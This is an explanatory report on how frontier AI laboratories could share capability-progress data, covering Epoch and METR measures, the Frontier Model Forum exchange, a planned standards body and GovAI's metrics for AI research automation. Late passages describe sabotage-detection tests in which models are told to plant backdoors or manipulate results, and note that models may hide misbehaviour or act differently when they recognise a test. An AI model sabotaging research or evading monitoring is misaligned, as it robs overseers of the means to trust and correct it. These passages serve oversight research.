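# How frontier AI laboratories could share data on capability progress, and whether it would help them coordinate

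## What would laboratories share, and with whom?

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers or laboratories. Each one tests its own models during and after training and keeps most of the results to itself. Under proposals for sharing capability data, developers would regularly tell one another, a government, some other outside body or the public how capable their newest models are and how fast they are improving. A capability indicator is any measurement of either.

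Which indicators are worth sharing depends on what outsiders can already find out, and that depends on how a company builds a model.

### From training to release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers have the model predict each next piece of a very large body of text from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, and engineers can watch it fall long before they have a finished product to test.

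In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. This works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, and says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Laboratories invest in both stages. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it attributed the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

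A model is internal until its developer releases it. After training, the developer still has to look for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, and in the meantime its own staff may already be using the model. For example, according to *The Fabled Fable 5*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release, largely because of its hacking ability, and released a guarded version, Claude Fable 5, a couple of months later. That is a long time in this field, as the public figures show.

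### What outsiders can measure

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. It combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. Epoch jointly estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Good results on hard benchmarks therefore count for more, without anyone setting the weights by hand. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. A ten-point gap should be an equally impressive step anywhere on the scale.

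Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A model's published score can change later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and the November newsletter gives it 169, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The score probably changed because Epoch refits the whole scale whenever new results come in.

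The other well-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to the AI model, usually six times each. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

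p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, since p is exactly one half when t equals h. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage; the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Nor does a two-hour horizon mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

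In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in early 2025.

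These numbers are more reliable for some uses than for others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples are not equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

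METR's tasks also differ from most office work in being self-contained and having clear success criteria. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### What they cannot see

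Published capability measurements mostly cover public models. METR sometimes tests a model before release, but its policy is to publish a time horizon only once the model is public, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Leaving out unreleased models can change the apparent trend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz looked at Anthropic's scores on a capability index in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. He wrote that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the estimate was about 1.9 times the old pace when internal models were included.

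Outsiders also know little about AI research automation, in which AI systems do AI research and development that people used to do. This may be the most important gap. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which such automation produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate. The companies hold the evidence on this automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines what Anthropic published on the subject in February 2026, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic's public report only summarized this evidence.

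Laboratories could also share data on their computing power. Epoch AI's public data on AI data centres and chip sales gives a rough idea of how much a company has, but not of how the company divides it between pretraining, reinforcement learning, research experiments and serving customers. That division matters. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when laboratories began to put more computing power into reinforcement learning. This change would have been hard to predict from total computing power alone.

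Inside information does not always make progress look faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the public trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He estimated the models' time horizons from their ECI scores, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. His estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Those multiples deserve some caution, because Naam had to convert one scale into another and because models were bound to do worse on messy office work than on METR's clean tasks. Still, inside evidence from Anthropic suggests that the public record understates the pace of progress, while inside evidence from OpenAI and Google suggests that it overstates how much the models can do unaided. Both could be true, but outsiders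 have no good way to tell without comparable data from all three companies.

### Where the information could go

Developers can share capability data with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already runs a narrow agreement for exchanging safety information. Rivals understand the figures best, but they also have the most to gain from them, because evidence that a new training method works gives them a reason to copy it.

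Laboratories can share information with a government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) gives the example of a developer that tells an agency about a novel capability or about early findings from red-teaming, in which staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses. Unlike a rival, a government does not sell a competing model and can make rules for the whole industry. That power makes companies nervous. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear that it will bring them regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

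A trusted third party is a body outside the companies that receives confidential data and passes on only what was agreed. METR has come closest to this role. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished facts about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR more, covering nearly all the information that others lack: metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

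The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to rely on METR's account of what it contained.

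The remaining route is publication, which also reaches rivals, so a company that will not show a figure to its competitors cannot publish it either. But publication lets anyone criticise the figure. Naam could make his comparison because OpenAI and Google had published their data, and he complained that Anthropic had released nothing as detailed.

### Progress reports and incident reports

Many of the existing arrangements for sharing information about AI deal with things going wrong. The Frontier Model Forum argues that people conflate three activities that need different designs. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions, and is meant for learning and preventing harm. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority of an event that meets a set definition, within a set time and usually because the law requires it. In incident response, the company's own technical,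 legal and security teams lead the work of containing the damage and recovering, often urgently.

Regular progress reporting belongs with information sharing rather than incident reporting. Suppose a developer finds that an internal model has doubled the speed of the company's research over a quarter. An incident-reporting law might never reveal this, because nothing has broken and no one has been hurt, though it could matter more than most incidents. Progress reports therefore have to be due on a regular schedule or when a model reaches a set capability level, not after an accident.

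The boundary is less clear for near-misses. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit these better than formal reports, since a very broad duty to report would overwhelm authorities with minor cases and discourage companies from passing on early signs. It also warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, because companies would respond by saying less. In slides for a NIST workshop (2026), held at the US standards agency two days after the brief, the Forum noted that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. As an industry body, it has an obvious interest in voluntary channels, but the distinction is sound regardless. A company that must report an accident within days needs a different form and different lawyers from one that sends in the same twenty figures every quarter.

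### What sharing would be for

One purpose is early warning. If automating AI research could compress years of progress into months, governments and the public need to know while they still have time to act, so they need information about internal models. Rough numbers would be enough, because the doubling time is the reliable part of METR's data, and a warning that the pace has changed does not depend on whether a model's time horizon is 20 hours or 40.

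Sharing data could also give laboratories a common picture of where each one stands. Each laboratory knows its own internal models but has to guess at the others', and one that wrongly believes it is behind may cut corners to catch up. The data would have to be shared often, because an annual report would mostly describe an outdated ranking. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The laboratories would also need to run the same tests in the same way to make their figures comparable, which early warning does not strictly require.

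The most demanding purpose is to check that companies keep to agreed limits. Some people want developers to practise pacing, which means deliberately choosing how fast frontier capabilities advance. One way is for several developers to agree not to pass a measured level of capability until they have met a stated safety condition. The exact figure matters here, and that is where the public measures are weak. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found amounts to more than four months of progress. If every company used the same tasks and the same human times, the error would at least shift the limit equally for all of them. But each company would have a reason to report a figure just under the limit, so somebody with no stake in the result would have to test the internal models, or at least check how the company had tested them.

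## What do frontier laboratories already tell one another?

Rival laboratories already exchange confidential information, mostly about attacks on their models and ways that people might misuse them. As far as the public record shows, hardly any of it concerns how fast the models are improving. That record is thin because the companies have not published their main agreement. The evidence comes from summaries by the Frontier Model Forum, which administers the agreement, and from whatever else the companies choose to announce.

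### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and eight others signed in September. Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and with governments about safety concerns, attempts to get around safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and emergent capabilities, which appear in a model unexpectedly. Under a broad reading, companies would have told their rivals about surprising jumps in their newest models. But the wording was vague, and nobody set up a way to check compliance.

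In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence in what each company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreeing on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

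Four of the indicators dealt with sharing information:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Has set up or joined a forum for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| That forum shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

The perfect score for joining a forum is weak evidence that companies share information about risks. Every company earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared such information there. The seven companies that met the last indicator did so largely through the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing with government, because both had signed memoranda giving the Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments.

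The true figures could be higher, because a company that shared a great deal in private but published nothing about it would have scored zero, and the commitments did not require companies to publicise such exchanges. But a yes-or-no score cannot distinguish a company that once warned a rival about a security flaw from one that sends test results every month. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier inquiry by MIT Technology Review, which asked the seven original signatories directly and heard back from six. It also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing models for dangers. Neither inquiry found a regular exchange of capability figures, though neither looked specifically for one.

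### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The scores predate the most important channel. The Frontier Model Forum dates from July 2023, and in March 2025 its six members signed an agreement to share information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* opens by promising exchanges about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances". The actual categories are narrower:

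- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy, which is a model's ability to act without human direction.

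The agreement would cover a finding that a member's internal model had become much better at hacking, which was Anthropic's main worry about Claude Mythos, but a score ten points above any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index would not be covered by itself. AI research automation is a borderline case. A member could reasonably report a model that can run research projects by itself, because such a model is certainly autonomous, but a steady rise in how much models speed up ordinary research might never look like a capability of concern.

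In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared information covered by the agreement. Taken literally, this includes information about capabilities of concern, but the only examples given are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum credited the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at its member companies, without saying what they were. The claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, but the Forum is an industry body describing its own project.

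The Forum's other work has a similar emphasis. The 2025 and 2026 issue briefs listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* mostly concern biological risk, cyber risk and security, and none has a title about the pace of progress. A March 2025 brief sets out preliminary reporting tiers for biological safety tests, so members have at least started developing a common way to report one kind of test.

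The agreement also restricts how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing safety tests and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. Deciding how fast to train the next model is not on the list. The closest entry is informing internal policies and governance frameworks directly related to safety, and a company might stretch that to justify delaying a model after hearing of a rival's alarming result. Using the same news to speed up would break the rules, but it would be very hard to prove, and a research director who has heard that a competitor's new model is far ahead cannot forget it when setting next quarter's budget.

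These restrictions make companies more willing to describe a weakness, because rivals may use the description only to fix their own weaknesses. The Forum also designed the exchange to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property. A scheme for sharing progress data could likewise limit how companies use what they receive, but it would have to permit different uses. If the scheme is meant to help companies coordinate their pace, it has to let them consider one another's figures when deciding how fast to go.

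#### What the unpublished text leaves unclear

The Forum has published only summaries of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous a capability must be before the agreement covers it, whether a member should report it during training or only near release, or who at the receiving company can see the information. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary and says it "enables" members to share, which suggests that a member may withhold information about a capability of concern without breaking any rule. It is also unclear what happens to a company that receives information but never shares any. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's scrutiny of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use unclear. The February update, published three months later, clarified very little of this.

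The Forum could easily fix part of the problem by publishing how many items members had shared in each category and how many members had contributed, without revealing what any item contained. It would be useful to know, for example, if members had shared nothing about capabilities of concern after a year and a half.

Membership is another limit. As of May 2026, the six companies in the exchange did not include SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, or any Chinese developer. The February update announced a plan to try out voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but did not name any. In May the Frontier Model Forum was still working on this expansion and was also exploring exchanges with governments. Six companies are enough to make an exchange about jailbreaks useful, but missing members matter much more for pacing, because a company that slows down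 wants to know what all of its serious competitors are doing.

### Copying and cross-testing

Companies have shared more when they had a common opponent. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. It is adversarial when it breaks the stronger model's terms of service. A copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several suppliers, so each company sees only some of the activity, and pooling the evidence helps all of them.

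This is good evidence that the channel works for commercially sensitive matters, but weaker evidence that the companies would share progress data. A company loses almost nothing by telling its rivals about a suspicious pattern of requests, and they all want the copying to stop. But it may lose its lead if it tells them that its latest training run went unusually well.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. To make the tests more informative, each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that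 the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, and that its own reasoning models answered more of these questions but made more mistakes.

The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other special access and then publish unflattering results. But the tests mostly measured how the models behaved rather than how capable they were, and all the models were already on the market. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same August. To reveal the pace of progress, a similar exercise would have to cover internal models, and each company would have to let a rival's staff see what it was about to sell. So far, companies have instead learned hard figures about their rivals' training from publications. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal training measurements, including loss curves, in November and December 2026.

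### Sharing in the companies' safety frameworks

A company could also commit in advance to telling others when one of its models becomes dangerous. This promise would fit naturally in its safety framework, the document that describes how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks. Frameworks often set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and crossing one is a definite event that a company could report to its peers.

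*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion concerns sharing information with industry peers and governments. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in governance, which includes transparency. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The study graded only what companies had written down, so a company could share more or less than its framework promises.

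Vague wording would also weaken a promise to share. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so the safeguards a company commits to depend partly on what other companies' models can do. The researchers worry that this could let the whole industry lower its standards. Companies also have to guess how capable their rivals' internal models are, and a company that overestimates them may conclude that its own model adds little risk and release it with weaker protections.

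### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate organisation that could eventually collect comparable data. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, mostly at the industry's expense. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies on 12 September to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the collaboration had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate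 on AI safety*, 2026).

The companies first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

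The planned body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. 李 lists four planned jobs: supporting outside tests of models before deployment, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accrediting independent auditors. Accreditation may come after companies have hired their auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges.

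The authority would probably need some capability data, even though regular progress reports are not among its planned jobs. It is supposed to set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, which requires a common measure of how capable each model is. If it also ran tests itself, it would have results for several companies' models on the same tasks under the same conditions, which the companies' own figures don't provide. The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up. Tests tied to deployment would still miss a model that a company used for its own research and never released.

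The choice of leaders could matter for confidential data too. 李 names Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a candidate for scientific adviser, and METR has already handled internal data from four laboratories. The list is tentative, and the group had not yet approached everyone on it.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint has substance, because under the planned standards authority three companies would help write the tests that their smaller competitors may later have to pass. The authority's founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although a model that reached the capability threshold could come under the standards later. Stan (2026)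 notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out what powers the authority would have over a company that failed a test or refused to take it.

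## Which internal measurements show how fast AI is speeding up AI research?

AI research automation is the most important kind of progress for laboratories to report, because it could change the pace of all the others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the feedback loop that worries people, in which AI systems improve the software used to build AI, and the more capable systems that result make further improvements. A company with enough computing power can run many copies of an automated researcher around the clock. The loop could still be slow, because experiments compete for the same computing power and companies take time to fit AI into their work.

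In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, breaks the letter into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to pace the research is a good way to address those risks. Internal measurements are most relevant to the first claim, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust.

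Faster AI research is dangerous partly because other things may not speed up as much. Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look better than it is. Laws and institutions also adapt only as fast as people can change them. And if a company needs far fewer researchers, fewer people will know its systems well enough to notice an error. But automation could also improve oversight, by freeing researchers to check the AI's work, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) leave much fuller records of what they did than people do. Useful monitoring therefore has to cover both the speed of research and how well people oversee it.

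Public benchmarks can show that a model can do research tasks, but as Anthropic concedes, none can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, meaning their scores were too high to tell them apart.

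### From faster coding to faster research

Much of the evidence from inside the companies is about code, which is easy to count. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and that AI makes it five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, while the coding shrinks to 8% of the original time. The whole project now takes 68% as long, so research goes 1/0.68, or about 1.5, times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the total speed-up is

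S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up 40% of research time, eliminating that time would make research only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend the other 60% choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The formula does not include the share of code written by AI, which companies often quote. AI could write 90% of the code at a company where coding is only a tenth of the work, which would limit the overall speedup. Or staff could spend as long checking the code as they used to spend writing it, in which case s is 1 and there is no speedup. Once the share reaches 90%, it can also rise by only ten more percentage points, however much research speeds up.

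Anthropic's figures show a gap between the share of code written with AI and the increase in engineers' output. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reported that the company's teams wrote 70–90% of their code with the help of Claude Code, its coding agent. The number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that each engineer merged per day had risen by 67%, far less than the roughly fivefold increase that would follow if engineers had only a fifth of the code left to write and output grew to match. The 70–90% share can also include code that a person mostly wrote. By the summer, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code, and according to The Decoder, human code review had become the new bottleneck.

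The amount of code is a somewhat better measure, but it also exaggerates the speedup. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, used economic models to estimate what this increase implied about a researcher's total effective output. If each line was as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than doubled that output in every model Kwa tried. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

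The estimate is so far below eight because researchers change what they do when code takes less effort to write. In the worked example, each project needs the same amount of code as before, so code output could rise at most 1.7 times. An eightfold rise means researchers are producing much more code per project, perhaps as extra tests, tools and analyses that they would once have skipped. These extras are useful, but presumably less useful than the code they would have written anyway. AI may also write longer code for the same task.

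### Why the evidence fits two opposite forecasts

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on where the use of AI in AI research was heading. The participants all recognised that leading AI companies were using AI throughout their research. According to CSET, some observers see this as evidence that full automation is on the way, perhaps with a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand and control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), found that the existing evidence could neither confirm nor rule out a rapid acceleration.

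One reason is that both forecasts predict similar data for a long time, with staff using more AI, writing more code and reporting that they save more hours. The forecasts differ over what happens when AI takes on the last tasks that need people, and the formula shows how sudden that change could be. Suppose AI does its part of the work a hundred times faster than people. If that part grows from 90% to 99% of the original work, an index of automation rises by only nine points, but research goes from about 9 times its original speed to about 50 times.

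Chan and colleagues raise the same problem. AI could take over nearly all research tasks while a single human activity, such as setting the overall direction of research, still limits the pace. The measurements would then show a lot of automation but little acceleration, and a sceptic could fairly call the fears overblown. If AI later learned to do that activity, progress could speed up dramatically even though the measurements changed only slightly.

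Since the workshop, an inside assessment by METR has found Anthropic developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that AI has had no effect on the pace. But a doubling is consistent both with AI progress that keeps accelerating itself and with progress that will soon hit a bottleneck.

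### GovAI's fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues published a list of 14 metrics in four groups: experiments, surveys, records of daily operations, and facts about the organisation. Some track how much research AI does, some how fast AI is progressing, and some how well people oversee the work. Chan and colleagues also rated how feasible each metric would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

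| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimental** | | |
| Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
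| **Survey** | | |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| **Operational** | | |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| **Organisational** | | |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
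| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Test scores and staff surveys are the easiest metrics to collect and the safest to share, and companies already publish plenty of both, but they are among the weaker guides to actual acceleration. The capital share looks more worthwhile, since finance departments already have the figures and they reveal no research methods. Any of the 14 metrics could become a field in a standard capability report.

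#### Experiments

Scores on research tasks, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or picking the more promising of two ideas, are the closest metric on the list to an early warning, since most of the others record automation that has already happened. Both companies and outside testers can run these tests. Rising scores mean that models could take over more of the work, but don't show whether they have. Like METR's tasks, these are tidier than real projects, and most of them cover software engineering. Answers can also leak into a model's training data, and a company may publish only its good results.

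Productivity trials are closer to real work. Researchers give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and mixed teams of people and AI, then compare the results. If AI alone starts to beat the mixed teams, people have stopped adding much. If the mixed teams stay ahead and their human members mainly checked the AI's output, then human oversight still improves the work. If the people and the AI divided up the tasks instead, the lead is not evidence about oversight.

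These trials are expensive because they need skilled machine-learning engineers, though a company that already has human results on a task can add an AI-only comparison cheaply. The choice of tasks can also decide the result, since vague, long problems favour mixed teams of humans and AI, while well-specified ones favour AI alone. A trial measures s only for the tasks in it, so estimating the speed of research also requires knowing what fraction of the work such tasks make up.

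Computing efficiency measures the results of research directly. A company calculates how much less computing power it needs than a year ago to reach the same test score, so needing half as much counts as a twofold improvement. If better methods are accelerating progress, computing efficiency should show a large and sustained rise. A company's falling pretraining loss also measures results, but it has its own complications.

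But efficiency figures do not show whether AI or people found the improvements, or even whether the improvements came from new ideas, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small computing budget and 26 times as efficient with a budget thirty times larger. A company that only spent more on training would therefore appear to have found better methods. Efficiency can also improve without any advance in the best score, if models need less and less compute to reach a middling one.

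The remaining two experiments concern oversight. In one, staff instruct a model to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or manipulate test results in a sealed copy of the company's research environment, then record how often the monitoring catches it. A rising detection rate is reassuring, though a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted. The other experiment tests whether models misbehave without being told to, but frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good results may overstate how well they behave outside tests.

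#### Surveys

A company can ask its researchers how much faster AI makes each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing the safety teams' answers with the pretraining team's would give some idea of which kind of research AI is speeding up more. Such surveys are easy to run, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. They may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they are used to it. Surveys can also miss some gains, because when AI has fully taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and no longer report the time it saves.

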